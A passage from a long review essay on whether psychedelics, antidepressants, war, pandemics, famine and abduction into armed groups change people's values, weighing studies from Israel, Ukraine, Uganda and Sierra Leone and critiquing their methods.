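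People may also misremember their old views as more different from their present ones than they were. Healio (2023) describes a survey of 2,374 people who said that a psychedelic had changed their beliefs. Of these, 36 per cent said they had been non-believers before the experience, and 13 per cent said they were non-believers after it. The survey by Nayak and colleagues, which asked people before they took the drug, found no such fall. Nayak and colleagues also compared how much consciousness people in the two surveys attributed to other things. The two groups gave similar answers about their views after the experience, but people in the older survey remembered attributing much less consciousness beforehand than people in the new survey reported before taking psilocybin. The increase in attributing consciousness to insects and plants is one of the few findings that persisted when researchers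 stopped relying on memory.

### Citalopram and harm

Most prescribed antidepressants also act on serotonin, but people taking them can rarely tell from the experience which drug they took. Citalopram, a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), slows the removal of serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. The psychologist Molly Crockett and her colleagues first tested its effects on morality in *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010). Healthy volunteers who took citalopram became more averse to personally harming someone in sacrificial dilemmas. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game, whereas patients with ventromedial damage reject unusually many.

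The dilemmas were hypothetical, so Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, used real money and pain. They gave 89 healthy people either 30 mg of citalopram or a placebo. Each person then made 172 choices between amounts of money for themselves and numbers of mildly painful electric shocks, either for themselves or for an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the researchers carried it out. Leaving out an adjustment for people's greater sensitivity to losses, the researchers modelled each choice as follows:

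value of accepting = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

Here κ is the person's aversion to harm. Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit, and someone with a κ near 1 would give up almost any sum to prevent one. The person is indifferent when the money offered per shock equals κ ÷ (1 − κ), so this is the price they put on a shock.

On placebo, the average price was 35p for a shock to oneself and 44p for a shock to the stranger. On citalopram, the prices were 60p and 73p, both roughly 70 per cent higher. Citalopram did not change how much pain people could tolerate, and changes in mood did not explain the result.

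Citalopram raised the price people put on their own pain as much as the price they put on a stranger's, so it did not make them put strangers further ahead of themselves. They already disliked causing pain, and the drug made them count it more heavily against money. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* discusses one possible explanation, that serotonin helps people hold back when they expect something bad to happen. In a separate experiment with 86 people, Crockett and colleagues tested levodopa, the Parkinson's drug. People on placebo put a higher price on a stranger's pain than on their own, but on levodopa the difference was not significant.

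These experiments used single doses and measured choices within hours, so they show a temporary change in motives rather than a change in values. People also might not endorse greater aversion to harm in every situation. The bioethicists John Harris and Sarah Chan asked whether a passenger who overpowered a terrorist on a plane would have done so if he had been averse to harming others. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the 2010 dilemmas involved harming innocent people, so they give little reason to think citalopram would stop anyone from restraining an attacker.

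### Months on an antidepressant

Patients take antidepressants for months or years, which gives a change more time to become lasting. Some say the drugs mute their emotions, including love and sympathy as well as sadness. Doctors call this emotional blunting. Depression can also dull feelings, so the illness may cause some of the blunting that patients attribute to the drug.

A father with blunted emotions may still value his daughter's music and go to all her concerts, but feel little when she plays. If he gradually stops going and no longer minds, his values may have changed too. Patients' reports of muted feelings do not show how often such changes happen.

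Antidepressants may also change personality. *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression* reports that, over six weeks in the trial with 59 depressed patients, those taking escitalopram became less neurotic, impulsive and disagreeable, as did those taking psilocybin. The trial had no untreated group, and people may become easier to get on with just because they are no longer depressed. These traits are also not values, so a patient could become calmer and kinder but still rank achievement and benevolence as before.

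### An extremist who took MDMA

MDMA, also known as ecstasy, releases serotonin and tends to make people feel warm towards others. The Independent reports that in February 2020, a man named Brendan took it in a University of Chicago study of whether the drug makes touch more pleasant. He had been the Midwest coordinator of Identity Evropa, a white supremacist group. According to Upworthy, about 30 minutes after taking 110 mg, he began to question why he thought as he did. Complex's *White Supremacist Denounces Beliefs After Taking MDMA* quotes him asking why he had thought it "okay to jeopardize relationships with just about everyone in my life". He later started therapy.

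Expectation is a less likely explanation here than in most psychedelic studies, because the experiment was about touch, not politics. But Brendan had other reasons to reconsider. Anti-fascist activists had exposed him the year before, and The Jerusalem Post reports that this cost him his job. He had also lost many of his closest relationships. He might have left the movement without MDMA, or the drug might have made it easier to admit something he already half believed. His case suggests that a person can endorse a change that began during a drug experience. It can't show that MDMA caused the change, let alone that it would have the same effect on other extremists. His story made the news because he changed, and we would not have heard about an extremist who took the drug and kept his opinions.

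### New values or new weights

Brendan does not mention a new value in his own explanation. He seems to have already cared about his friends and family, and to have decided that they mattered more than the movement. Crockett's volunteers disliked causing pain before they took citalopram, and the drug made them dislike it more. The changes that people report after psilocybin mostly concern other people, nature and the meaning of their lives, which many of them already cared about. If these drugs affect values at all, the evidence suggests that they are more likely to change how much weight people give to existing values than to create new ones.

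For psychedelics this conclusion is tentative, because most participants volunteered for the experience and many were already spiritual, open-minded or liberal. In such a group, a drug that strengthened people's existing values would produce the same results as one that made everyone kinder. Simonsson and colleagues raise the possibility that psychedelics amplify the influence of the political surroundings in which people take them. If so, the same dose might strengthen a nationalist's loyalty at a rally and an environmentalist's love of nature in a forest. Researchers could test this by having people with very different priorities complete Schwartz's questionnaire before taking psilocybin and again a year later, then asking whether they stand by any change.

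## Adults after war, disaster and famine

Wars, terrorist attacks and pandemics are a better test than psychedelics of whether events can alter the values of an ordinary population, because they also affect people who had no wish to change. People who take psychedelics usually choose to, and many expect the drug to change them. According to Schwartz's theory, people under threat will put more weight on conservation values, which concern protection and order, and less on openness to change.

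### Security after a collective shock

*Value changes during war* (2025) surveyed 600 Jewish Israelis aged 18 to 35 several weeks before Hamas's attack in October 2023, and again eight months later. By then, participants cared more about the security of society and having power over others, and less about achievement and freedom of action. Universal concern, which covers justice and equality for everyone, fell more among those who felt in greater personal danger. The war is a more likely cause of these changes than ageing, although the study had no comparison group. At the rate in the German panels, people of this age would become less open to change by only about 0.02 SD in eight months.

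Ukrainians' average values seem to have changed less, even though their war has lasted longer. *Nothing Ever Happened?* compares surveys from before and during Russia's full-scale invasion and finds that most values in 2024 were close to their pre-war averages, though people had become more attached to their own group. *Stability for ourselves, well-being for others. How did we change?*, an article in the magazine The Ukrainians, reports that security was already among Ukrainians' top values in 2012 and in January 2022. It may therefore have had little room to rise. The wartime surveys also probably missed many of those worst affected, since millions had fled the country or were living under occupation.

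Although the averages were stable, individuals' answers changed a lot. For most of the attitudes in the Ukrainian study, a person's answer before the invasion poorly predicted their answer during it, and about as many people's scores rose as fell. War may change different people's values in opposite directions, but scores also change a good deal in peacetime, as they did in the Dutch panel. To find out how much of the change in Ukraine came from the war, researchers would need to ask the same questions over the same interval in a country at peace.

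Living near a war seems not to have changed how much Lithuanians value security. *Changes in Perceived Safety, Safety as a Value, and News Consumption* (Vepštas, Krivickas and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of 4,859 people from 2018, 2020 and 2023 and found that security was equally important to Lithuanians each time. It cites a 2024 poll in which 70 per cent of respondents saw Russia as a real threat.

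Terrorist attacks can have an immediate effect on people's values. *Values Following a Major Terrorist Incident* found that Finnish adolescents rated security higher the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than a matched group had beforehand, but later groups gave ratings closer to the original level. Christopher Peterson and Martin Seligman's *Character strengths before and after September 11* (2003) used online questionnaires from 4,817 people. Those who answered in the two months after the attacks rated themselves higher on seven strengths, including kindness, love and teamwork, than those who answered before, and ratings were still elevated ten months later. But different people answered before and after, and the attacks may have changed who chose to take part.

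The largest reported shift in values occurred in 39 Israeli adolescents, and studies of adults have found nothing comparable. *Early Adolescents' Value Development at War Time* (Daniel, Fortuna and colleagues, 2013) found that the adolescents' combined score for tradition, power and security rose by about 1.4 SD during and after the 2006 war with Hezbollah. The first survey took place 12 days into the war, so their values before it are unknown. They also spent four weeks of this period at a summer camp in Detroit, which might have strengthened their attachment to their own traditions even without a war.

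### The pandemic

Several research teams had measured people's values shortly before COVID-19 appeared. *Changes in values and well-being amidst the COVID-19 pandemic in Poland* (Bojanowska, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 215 adults nine months before the first lockdown, then two and four weeks into it. They used a newer version of Schwartz's questionnaire that divides the ten values into 19. The last row below is the average of all 19 scores.

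| Value (1 to 6) | Before | Two weeks in | Four weeks in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal security | 4.85 | 4.96 | 4.89 |
| Security of society | 5.00 | 5.11 | 5.05 |
| Obeying rules | 4.38 | 4.55 | 4.53 |
| Independent thought | 4.84 | 5.02 | 5.05 |
| Hedonism | 4.21 | 4.09 | 4.04 |
| All 19 values | 4.34 | 4.41 | 4.39 |

Both kinds of security rose by about 0.14 SD in the first two weeks. Even the fastest-changing value in the Dutch panel would ordinarily take six to seven years to change that much. Two weeks later, the increase had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant.

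Part of the increase may also come from how people used the scale. The scores are not centred, and participants gave higher ratings in general during the lockdown. If we subtract the rise in the overall average, security rose by only 0.04 points after two weeks and not at all after four. Independent thought rose more than security did, which is the opposite of what the circle predicts. *How personal values follow the societal lockdown due to COVID-19* (Potocan and Nedelko, 2023) found that 85 business students in Slovenia gave lower ratings to all four groups of values during lockdown, then moved back towards their earlier ratings. As in Ben's case, people can rate everything lower without changing their priorities.

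*Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times*, an Australian study by Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, largely avoids this problem because participants had to choose the most and least important items from a set. Values had been stable for three years before the pandemic. In April 2020, the 2,321 people surveyed put more weight on conservation and less on openness to change. By the end of the year, openness had recovered and conservation had fallen back only slightly, while self-transcendence had declined. People who worried more about catching the virus showed larger changes. This is the best evidence that a shock can change people's priorities for longer than a few weeks.

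Personal losses may matter more than the general level of danger. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* (Vecchione, 2022) followed 187 people from July 2020, when there were few infections, to the peak of the second wave in November. Average values did not change, but people whose income had fallen since the pandemic began were more likely to put more weight on conservation.

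*Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hannes, Schiffer and von Nitzsch, 2024) describes a theory by the psychologists Anat Bardi and Robin Goodwin that may explain why many of these shifts fade. In their theory, an event brings a value to mind, but the value becomes lastingly more important only if something keeps activating it, the person keeps thinking it over, or the event was very powerful. In the paper's surveys of 1,328 German students between 2019 and 2022, most changes reversed as the pandemic became routine, but freedom and independence remained more important than before.

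### Soldiers on deployment

Soldiers are easier to study than civilians because their deployments are scheduled. Langner, Börke and colleagues (2024), in *Burnout and moral injuries after foreign deployment among medical personnel*, gave Schwartz's questionnaire to 91 German medical soldiers a few weeks before they left for Kosovo, Afghanistan, Mali or elsewhere, and again up to six months after they returned. None of the ten values changed significantly. The average score for benevolence, for example, fell from 0.61 to 0.56, which is less than 0.1 SD.

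The soldiers also seem to have kept roughly the same order when ranked by how much they valued benevolence. Langner and colleagues do not report this directly, but their averages, standard deviations and test results imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 between benevolence scores before and after deployment, which is high for a values questionnaire. The sample was too small to rule out a modest average change, and the study had no comparison group of soldiers who had stayed at home.

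Ralph Sundberg's thesis, *Values and Attitudes across Peace Operations*, similarly found that the values of soldiers in two Swedish contingents in northern Afghanistan were highly stable, and that combat had little or no effect on them. But the Swedes saw limited combat, and many of the Germans served in Kosovo, which was fairly calm by then. Neither study provides much evidence about soldiers who kill people or watch their friends die.

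### Sharing after civil war

*Violent Conflict and Behavior* (2012), by Maarten Voors, Eleonora Nillesen and colleagues, is an economic study of how people share money after a war. In 2009, about 300 people in 35 rural communities in Burundi, where a civil war had begun in 1993, chose between ways of dividing real money between themselves and an anonymous person from their own village. Those exposed to more violence gave up more for their neighbours. They also took more risks and were less willing to wait for a larger payment. People who have seen their neighbours killed may have good reason to doubt that they will live to receive a later payment, so their impatience is not necessarily a sign of poor self-control.

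The people who experienced violence may have been more generous to begin with. Rebels might, for example, attack close-knit villages because these organise resistance. Voors and colleagues argued that the attacks had little to do with how generous villagers were, and checked this with instrumental variables. This method uses only the differences in violence that come from outside factors, here a village's altitude and its distance from the capital. The comparison is fair if these factors affect generosity only through violence. That may not hold, because remote villages also have less trade and may rely more on mutual help.

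People who leave can also distort the results. Suppose five villagers would each give away 40 francs and five would give 20, for an average of 30. If three of the less generous villagers flee, the average rises to about 34, although nobody has become more generous. In *Civil War and Social Cohesion* (2014), Michael Gilligan, Benjamin Pasquale and Cyrus Samii found signs of this in Nepal. Communities that had suffered more violence were more cooperative than similar communities that had suffered less, partly because less public-spirited people had been more likely to leave. But those who stayed also seemed to have learned to cooperate in order to cope.

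In *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), Michal Bauer, Christopher Blattman and colleagues brought together nearly 20 studies with data from more than 40 countries, including some of people whom armed groups had abducted as children. People exposed to violence tended to take part in more community groups and to behave more generously in experiments. The studies covered very different wars, so no single form of selection is likely to explain all the results. Natural disasters may have a similar effect. Alessandra Cassar, Andrew Healy and Carl von Kessler found that Thai villagers hit by the 2004 tsunami were more trusting several years later than villagers it had not hit. Unlike the Burundians, they were also more cautious about risk.

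Later studies are less encouraging. In *Ethnic Riots and Prosocial Behavior* (2019), Anselm Hager, Krzysztof Krakowski and Max Schaub studied Osh, a city in Kyrgyzstan where rioters killed hundreds of people, mostly Uzbeks, in 2010. They reported that people in the attacked neighbourhoods were less generous, even towards their own ethnic group. Some Uzbeks felt that other Uzbeks had abandoned them. Charlotte Fiedler's 2023 review of research on armed conflict and social cohesion concluded that a growing majority of studies find harm, especially to trust. The effect of violence may depend on whether neighbours face a common enemy or suspect one another.

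### Neighbours and outsiders

Where war makes people more generous, it may do so only towards their own group. Bauer, Cassar and colleagues ran sharing experiments with children in Georgia after its 2008 war with Russia and with adults in Sierra Leone after its civil war. *War's Enduring Effects on the Development of Egalitarian Motivations and In-Group Biases* (2014) reports that people more affected by the war chose more equal divisions with members of their own group, but not with outsiders. The effect was strongest in those who had been between the ages of about 7 and 20 during the war, and weak in those who had been older. Bauer and Blattman's synthesis also found some evidence of this favouritism, although few of the studies had tested generosity towards outsiders.

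In Schwartz's terms, war seems to strengthen benevolence but not universalism. The Israeli survey partly supports this, because people who felt in greater danger lost more of their concern for everyone's welfare. Ukrainians' greater attachment to their own group also partly supports it.

The experiments do not prove that anyone's values changed. A farmer who lost his cattle in a raid may depend on his neighbours and share with them because he expects help in return. Anonymous games make this explanation less likely, since the recipient cannot know whom to repay, but the farmer may share out of habit. In either case, he would have new reasons to share but might not care about his neighbours any more than before.

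### Growth that survivors report

Many survivors say that trauma gave them better priorities, a change psychologists call post-traumatic growth. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The mediating role of personal values between COVID-19-related posttraumatic growth*, gave the standard questionnaire to 226 Chinese students in quarantine, and more than half reported moderate or high growth. The questionnaire lists changes such as appreciating life more and feeling closer to others, and respondents rate how much they have experienced each one because of the event. To answer accurately, they must remember what they were like before the event, compare that with what they are like now, and work out how much of the difference the event caused.

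In *Does Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth Reflect Genuine Positive Change?* (2009), Patricia Frazier, Howard Tennen and colleagues tested whether people can accurately judge how much they have grown after trauma. They asked more than 1,500 American undergraduates about matters such as their relationships, sense of purpose and appreciation of life, then asked again about two months later. 122 of the students went through a traumatic event in between. The growth these students reported was largely unrelated to how much their answers had changed. On average, students who reported more growth had become more distressed, whereas those whose answers had improved had become less distressed. Believing that one has grown may therefore be partly a way of coping.

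Two months may be too short for real growth, but longer studies have not settled the question. In *Does Growth Require Suffering?* (2019), Judith Mangelsdorf, Michael Eid and Maike Luhmann combined 122 studies that followed people over time. Self-esteem, relationships and a sense of mastery tended to improve after major events, but just as much after good events as after bad ones. Spirituality and sense of meaning did not generally improve. Most of the studies with a comparison group found no significant difference between people who had gone through the event and people who had not. Some survivors surely do change their priorities, but we can't reliably estimate how many from their own reports.

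### Moral injury

Some people come home from war convinced that they have done something unforgivable. The psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues called this moral injury, meaning lasting distress at having done, failed to prevent or witnessed something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay had earlier used the term for betrayal by someone in authority. Moral injury differs from the fear central to many cases of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and a soldier who was never in danger can have a moral injury.

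Moral injury presupposes that a person still holds the value she violated, or at least holds it again. Suppose an army medic follows an order to turn away a wounded foreign child, and years later still cannot forgive herself. Her guilt makes sense only if she thinks the child's life mattered more than the order. If the war had taught her not to care about foreign children, she might remember the episode without distress.

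It may have lapsed in between. Perhaps she felt nothing at the time and was horrified only once she was home. Her distress might also be fear of what other people would think, which requires knowing the norm but not caring about the child. One could ask whether she would still feel guilty if she were certain nobody would find out.

We also can't use rates of moral injury to measure how many soldiers keep their values, because those who stop caring will not have it. A low rate could mean that few soldiers did anything they thought was wrong or that many no longer mind. The medical soldiers in Langner and colleagues' study averaged 21.8 on a moral injury scale from 9 to 54, and were troubled more by what others had done than by their own actions. Their values barely changed, so it is more plausible that few of them did anything they thought was wrong than that many no longer mind.

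People who care more about others may suffer more after a war. *Personal values in soldiers after military deployment* (Zimmermann, Firnkes and colleagues, 2014) studied 117 German soldiers who had recently returned from Afghanistan. Each additional point on the universalism scale was associated with 2.3 times the odds of PTSD, while soldiers who valued power and pleasure more had lower odds. We would expect this if soldiers who cared strongly about others kept caring and were hurt by what they saw. But the researchers measured values only after deployment, and PTSD often dulls enjoyment, which could explain why soldiers with PTSD valued pleasure less.

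### The Ik of Uganda

The anthropologist Colin Turnbull made the best-known claim that hardship can destroy a whole people's kindness. He lived among the Ik, a small group in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda, during a severe famine in the mid-1960s. In *The Mountain People* (1972), he wrote that parents left children to fend for themselves from about the age of three, that the strong took food from the old, and that people laughed at one another's suffering. He concluded that kindness is a luxury people drop when their survival is at stake, and proposed that the government break up the Ik and scatter them.

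Other scholars soon challenged his account. The linguist Bernd Heine, who worked with the Ik in the 1980s, argued in *The Mountain People: Some Notes on the Ik of North-Eastern Uganda* (1985) that Turnbull knew too little of their language and relied partly on informants who were not Ik. Heine also found that the Ik had long farmed, whereas Turnbull had described them as hunters whom the government had recently forced to farm.

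Even if Turnbull reported events accurately, refusing to share food in a famine is weak evidence that people have stopped caring about each other. A woman with one bowl of porridge may feed her son and turn away her neighbour, though she would gladly feed both if she had two bowls. The laughter would be stronger evidence, because people don't have to give up any food to avoid laughing at a starving man. But an outsider who spoke the language poorly could easily misunderstand why people were laughing.

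In *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (2020), Cathryn Townsend, Athena Aktipis and colleagues tested the Ik's generosity with the dictator game, in which one person receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give to an anonymous other. Ik players gave about as much as people elsewhere, who on average give a little over a quarter of the money. They gave more when the researchers described the game in terms of helping someone in need, or mentioned the spirits that the Ik believe punish selfish people. Townsend and colleagues accept that Turnbull may have seen real selfishness, but attribute it to the famine rather than to Ik culture.

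Townsend's experiments took place about fifty years after the famine, which means few of the players can have been adults during it. The results show that the community's norms of sharing survived or recovered, but they don't show that any one person cared about others throughout.

In 1944 and 1945, the American physiologist Ancel Keys put 36 conscientious objectors on a semi-starvation diet for 24 weeks, then followed their recovery. They had volunteered partly to help relief workers learn how to feed starving civilians. They lost about a quarter of their body weight, became irritable and withdrawn, and thought constantly about food. A few broke the diet, and at least one confessed in great distress, but most kept to it until the end. Their wider interests gradually returned once they were eating normally. Hunger had greatly changed what they thought about and what moved them, but most still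 acted on the commitment that had led them to volunteer. The experiment did not test how they would choose between feeding themselves and feeding their children.

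## Children abducted into armed groups

Armed groups have kidnapped children, some of them under ten, and made them rob, beat and kill people. If violence and indoctrination can replace what a person cares about, children should be especially vulnerable, because they have had less time to form their own values than most adults who go to war.

### Why abduction in Uganda resembles an experiment

Researchers often can't tell whether fighting changed a young man or whether he joined because he was already different. This problem is smaller in northern Uganda, where hardly anyone joined the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) willingly after it killed and mutilated civilians in 1991. The LRA, which Joseph Kony formed in the late 1980s to fight the government, survived by kidnapping an estimated 60,000 to 80,000 young people.

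*The Consequences of Child Soldiering* (Blattman and Annan, 2010) argues that chance largely determined whom the rebels took. Bands of ten to twenty raided isolated farms at night and seized everyone who could carry loot. They later released young children and older adults. Former raid leaders said they had attacked whatever homes they came across, rich or poor. This makes the raids close to a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control sort people into groups almost at random.

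Survey data support the raid leaders' account. Before the war, the families of abducted and non-abducted youths had similar amounts of land, livestock and parental schooling. The two groups differed only in year of birth and household size, the latter probably because small bands avoided very large households. By contrast, youths who joined a government militia came from poorer families, so the survey could detect selection where it existed.

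The survey recorded what families were like before the war, but not what the boys themselves were like. A quick or wary boy may have been better at hiding from the rebels. Blattman and Annan calculate that an unmeasured trait would have to matter about as much as a boy's age and birthplace to halve the estimated effect of abduction on his schooling. The youths the rebels never took also lived through the war, so the comparison measures only the added effect of abduction.

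### Schooling, work and conduct

In 2005 and 2006, Blattman and Annan surveyed 741 males aged 14 to 30, 462 of whom the rebels had abducted. To avoid missing people who had moved away, they asked heads of households to name the people who had lived there in 1996, then traced 84 per cent of the survivors they selected. Abductions lasted from one day to ten years, with an average of about nine months. The rebels had forced two thirds of the abductees to commit a crime or an act of violence, and a fifth to commit murder. The estimates below adjust for age, birthplace and family background.

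| Outcome | Average without abduction | Effect of abduction |
|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling | 7.6 | −0.75 |
| Can read a book or newspaper | 80% | −15 points |
| Any work in the past month | 61% | +3 points |
| Skilled work or own business | 12% | −5 points |
| Daily earnings | not given | −28% |
| Symptoms of distress (index) | 3.8 | +0.57 |
| Kinds of social support received (of 14) | 5.5 | −0.16 |
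| Physical fight in the past six months | 7% | −2 points |
| Hostile behaviour, such as threats | 7% | +3 points |

The article describes the loss of earnings as a third, but the estimate is on a logarithmic scale and works out at 28 per cent. The effects on social support, fights and having any work were not statistically significant. The rise in hostile behaviour was significant, but it disappeared in almost every other version of the analysis.

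In this study, youths whom the rebels had abducted were less likely than their neighbours to be able to read or to have skilled work, but they reported no more fights and about as much help from family and friends. Their schooling was about 0.25 standard deviations lower, while their social support was only 0.06 lower. Fewer than 2 per cent of those who returned said their family or community insulted or feared them.

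The measures of competence are limited, however. The survey did not test memory, reasoning or self-control, and earnings depend on money for tools or a bicycle as well as on ability. The 0.75 years of lost schooling almost exactly match the average length of an abduction, so the youths seem to have missed a chance to gain competence rather than lost abilities they already had.

Peaceful conduct is also weak evidence of values. *From Violence to Voting* (Blattman, 2009) cites research in which formerly abducted youths tended to respond passively to harassment, partly to avoid stigma and show their neighbours that they were peaceful. Some also feared their own capacity for aggression, which suggests that they disapproved of violence even if they no longer trusted themselves. The estimate for fights is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 6 points fewer to 2 points more, and the upper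 end would be an increase of over a quarter.

Abduction left some youths with lasting distress. About 37 per cent of former abductees relived traumatic events in nightmares, compared with 25 per cent of youths who had not been abducted. Among abductees, each additional kind of violent act they had committed was associated with 0.27 points more distress, compared with 0.15 for each kind they had witnessed or suffered. We would expect this if they believed their actions were wrong, as in moral injury, but the youths who committed the most violence may also have been in the most danger.

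### Voting and community leadership

Abduction seems to have made young men more active in politics. Using the same survey, Blattman found that 40 per cent of non-abducted adults had voted in a 2005 referendum on multi-party politics, and he estimated that abduction raised turnout by 11 percentage points. Abduction also roughly doubled the proportion who were community mobilisers, whom villagers elect to organise meetings, from about 3 per cent to between 6 and 7 per cent.

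Blattman found no general increase in altruism among former abductees, who were no more likely to volunteer or to join most kinds of community group. They were about 7 percentage points less likely to be in the least prosocial quarter of the sample, though this difference could be due to chance. Blattman writes that their prosocial behaviour was lower, which is the opposite of what this figure suggests.

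Youths who had witnessed more kinds of violence were more likely to vote and to lead. Village elders said that abduction had "matured" the young men, and one thought it had given them the courage to speak their minds. These accounts suggest that the men became more confident, not that they cared more about other people. The finding on voting and leadership is better evidence that their neighbours accepted them, since villagers are unlikely to elect someone they fear.

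### Who came home and what they reported

About a fifth of the males whom the LRA abducted never returned, and nearly all of them have probably died. If the survivors were already unusually public-spirited, abduction could appear to raise turnout without changing anyone. But about 80 of every 100 abductees came home, and 51 per cent of those, or about 41, voted. Abduction could have had no effect only if almost none of the missing 20 would have voted had they lived. Blattman reasonably considers this very unlikely.

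The same calculation is less reassuring about violence. If 7 per cent of the 80 who returned got into fights, that is about six people. If half of the missing 20 would also have done so, the rate would be about 16 per cent, more than twice that of the comparison group. Boys who took to the rebels' way of life may also have been less likely to escape, so the survey could have missed the people whose values had changed most.

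People missing from the data also weaken some of the evidence on competence. Blattman and Annan tested a worst case by removing the most successful youths from the comparison group. They write that none of their results changed direction, but their figures show that the results for schooling and earnings did. In this scenario, abductees had 0.23 more years of schooling than the others. Their literacy was still 9 points lower, so the literacy gap is the firmest evidence of lost competence.

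The measure of aggression also relied on what the young men told an interviewer. If two thirds of aggressive youths had concealed it, the true rate of fighting would be about 21 per cent. Blattman argues that aggression would still be uncommon in that case, but 21 per cent is not especially low. Former abductees also had more reason to hide aggression, because they had to convince their neighbours that they were no longer dangerous.

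### Lasting hostility in Sierra Leone

Participants in the Ugandan survey answered questions only once. In Sierra Leone, Theresa Betancourt and her colleagues began following former child soldiers in 2002, just after an 11-year civil war, and interviewed them again in 2004, 2008 and 2016–17, so they could see how people changed after coming home. But they had almost no comparison group of children who had never been soldiers.

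The early results suggest that committing violence can do lasting harm. In *Sierra Leone's Former Child Soldiers*, Betancourt, Borisova and colleagues (2010) followed 156 children for two years and found that those who had wounded or killed people became more hostile. Those who had survived rape were also more anxious and hostile, but had more confidence and more prosocial attitudes. In a second paper with the same main title, Betancourt, Brennan and colleagues (2010) followed 260 children until 2008. Killing or injuring people predicted a decline in prosocial behaviour, as did stigma after the war. Going to school, having social support and gaining acceptance partly offset the decline.

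There is a hint of the same pattern in Uganda, where Blattman found that, among former abductees, each additional kind of violent act a youth had committed was associated with a 1.4-point higher chance of a recent fight, though not with more quarrels or threats. In both countries, commanders may have picked the more aggressive boys to do the killing. Even if the violence caused the hostility, it could have done so by weakening self-control or by reducing concern for others.

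*Stigma and Acceptance of Sierra Leone's Child Soldiers* (Betancourt, Thomson and colleagues, 2019), the most recent follow-up with full results, covers 323 of the original 491 child soldiers. They were 28 on average, and 26 per cent said they had killed or injured someone in the war. Their average score for hostile and disruptive behaviour had fallen to 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 4. Their average for prosocial attitudes was 3.1 out of 4, although the men's scores had dropped sharply since the war.

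These averages obscure a serious problem of violence at home. Of the former child soldiers with a partner, 39 per cent said they had physically assaulted their partner in the past year, compared with 13 per cent in a national survey. The surveys may have asked about violence differently, but the gap is large. It is the strongest evidence in either country that former child soldiers' conduct differs substantially from other people's.

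Their competence also looks different from the Ugandans'. With help from aid organisations, 80 per cent had finished primary school, compared with 44 per cent of people of similar age and sex nationally, which suggests that children can make up the schooling they miss. Even with this schooling, only 40 per cent were working, compared with 82 per cent nationally.

### What acceptance did

Betancourt (2025), in *Shadows into Light*, describes the main trend over two decades as healing and growing acceptance. The 2016–17 figures only partly support this. Reported stigma had fallen from 2.3 in 2004 to 0.5 on a nine-point scale, but community acceptance had also fallen, from 1.8 to 1.5 out of 2. Nearly half the sample still had symptoms of anxiety or depression above the usual clinical threshold, though local clinicians had not validated that threshold.

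To find out whether acceptance mattered, Betancourt and colleagues grouped people by how their families and communities had treated them since the war. About two thirds had faced little stigma throughout. Another 24 per cent had faced a lot at first but gained acceptance later. The remaining 10 per cent, 33 people, saw little improvement. All but one were men, and 66 per cent had killed or injured someone, compared with 19 per cent of those who had always faced little stigma.

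After adjustment for age, sex and war experiences, the 33 people had 2.4 times the odds of possible PTSD and 3 times the odds of having attempted suicide, compared with those who had met little stigma from the start. Their odds of having been in trouble with the police were 4.5 times as high, but only 16 people in the whole sample had been, so this estimate is very uncertain. Those who gained acceptance later had been through as much in the war as the 33, but as adults they were generally not significantly worse off than the group that had met little stigma from the start.

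The article's table of unadjusted rates does not fit this account. It gives the highest rates of possible PTSD (43 per cent) and attempted suicide (21 per cent) for the people who gained acceptance, not for the 33 who did not. These rates would roughly match the odds ratios for the 33, so two columns may have been switched.

Even if the odds ratios are right, they don't establish that acceptance helped. A man who shouts at his relatives may lose their support as a result. Betancourt and colleagues acknowledge that better mental health may have led to greater acceptance. Each plausibly affects the other. If so, peaceful conduct after a war depends partly on how neighbours behave, so it can't be a pure measure of the returning child's values.

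### Forced obedience and adopted values

Suppose rebels order a boy of 13 to club another boy who tried to escape. He may obey only because they will kill him if he refuses, without approving of the beating or adopting the rebels' values. Or he may adopt their values and come to believe that deserters deserve to die.

The LRA used both fear and persuasion. It punished escape attempts with beatings or death, often carried out by other abductees. To bind children to the group, it made some of them kill members of their own families. In *The Industrial Organization of Rebellion*, Beber and Blattman (2010) modeled how a rebel leader would choose between punishment, reward and indoctrination. They concluded that a leader almost always does better by coercing children than by rewarding them, and coercion does not require the children to share his goals.

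Most abductees eventually escaped, usually when nobody was watching them or in the confusion of battle, which suggests that fear had kept many of them there. But a boy might run away only to save his own life, so escaping does not prove that he objected to the killing. Youths who had spent longer with the rebels were no more aggressive after they returned, which is better evidence that captivity had not gradually taught them to approve of violence.

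Some abductees believed what the rebels told them. In interviews with Blattman, several described a moment when they saw through the LRA's propaganda and decided to run, sometimes after witnessing a killing that seemed senseless. The propaganda included the false factual claim that the rebels were taking over the government and the claim that their violence was righteous, which is closer to a value. Some of these youths may have held the LRA's values for a time and then rejected them, though their reaction to the killings suggests that they had kept an older standard. But they gave these accounts after coming home to an amnesty and a forgiving community, where it was easier to say that they had been deceived than that they had once agreed.

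Age might also matter. Abductees under 18 stayed with the LRA for ten months on average and older ones for six, which Blattman and Annan attribute to children being easier to indoctrinate. Yet those abducted younger were no more hostile afterwards. Many abductions were short, whereas a school has years to teach an ideology, so they are a weak test of whether children can absorb new values. Sierra Leone's child soldiers are a better test, because they joined at about 11 and stayed for three years on average. Most did not report being hostile as adults, but the questionnaires measured their behaviour and attitudes after the war, not whether they had ever approved of what the fighters did.

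## Children raised in Romanian institutions

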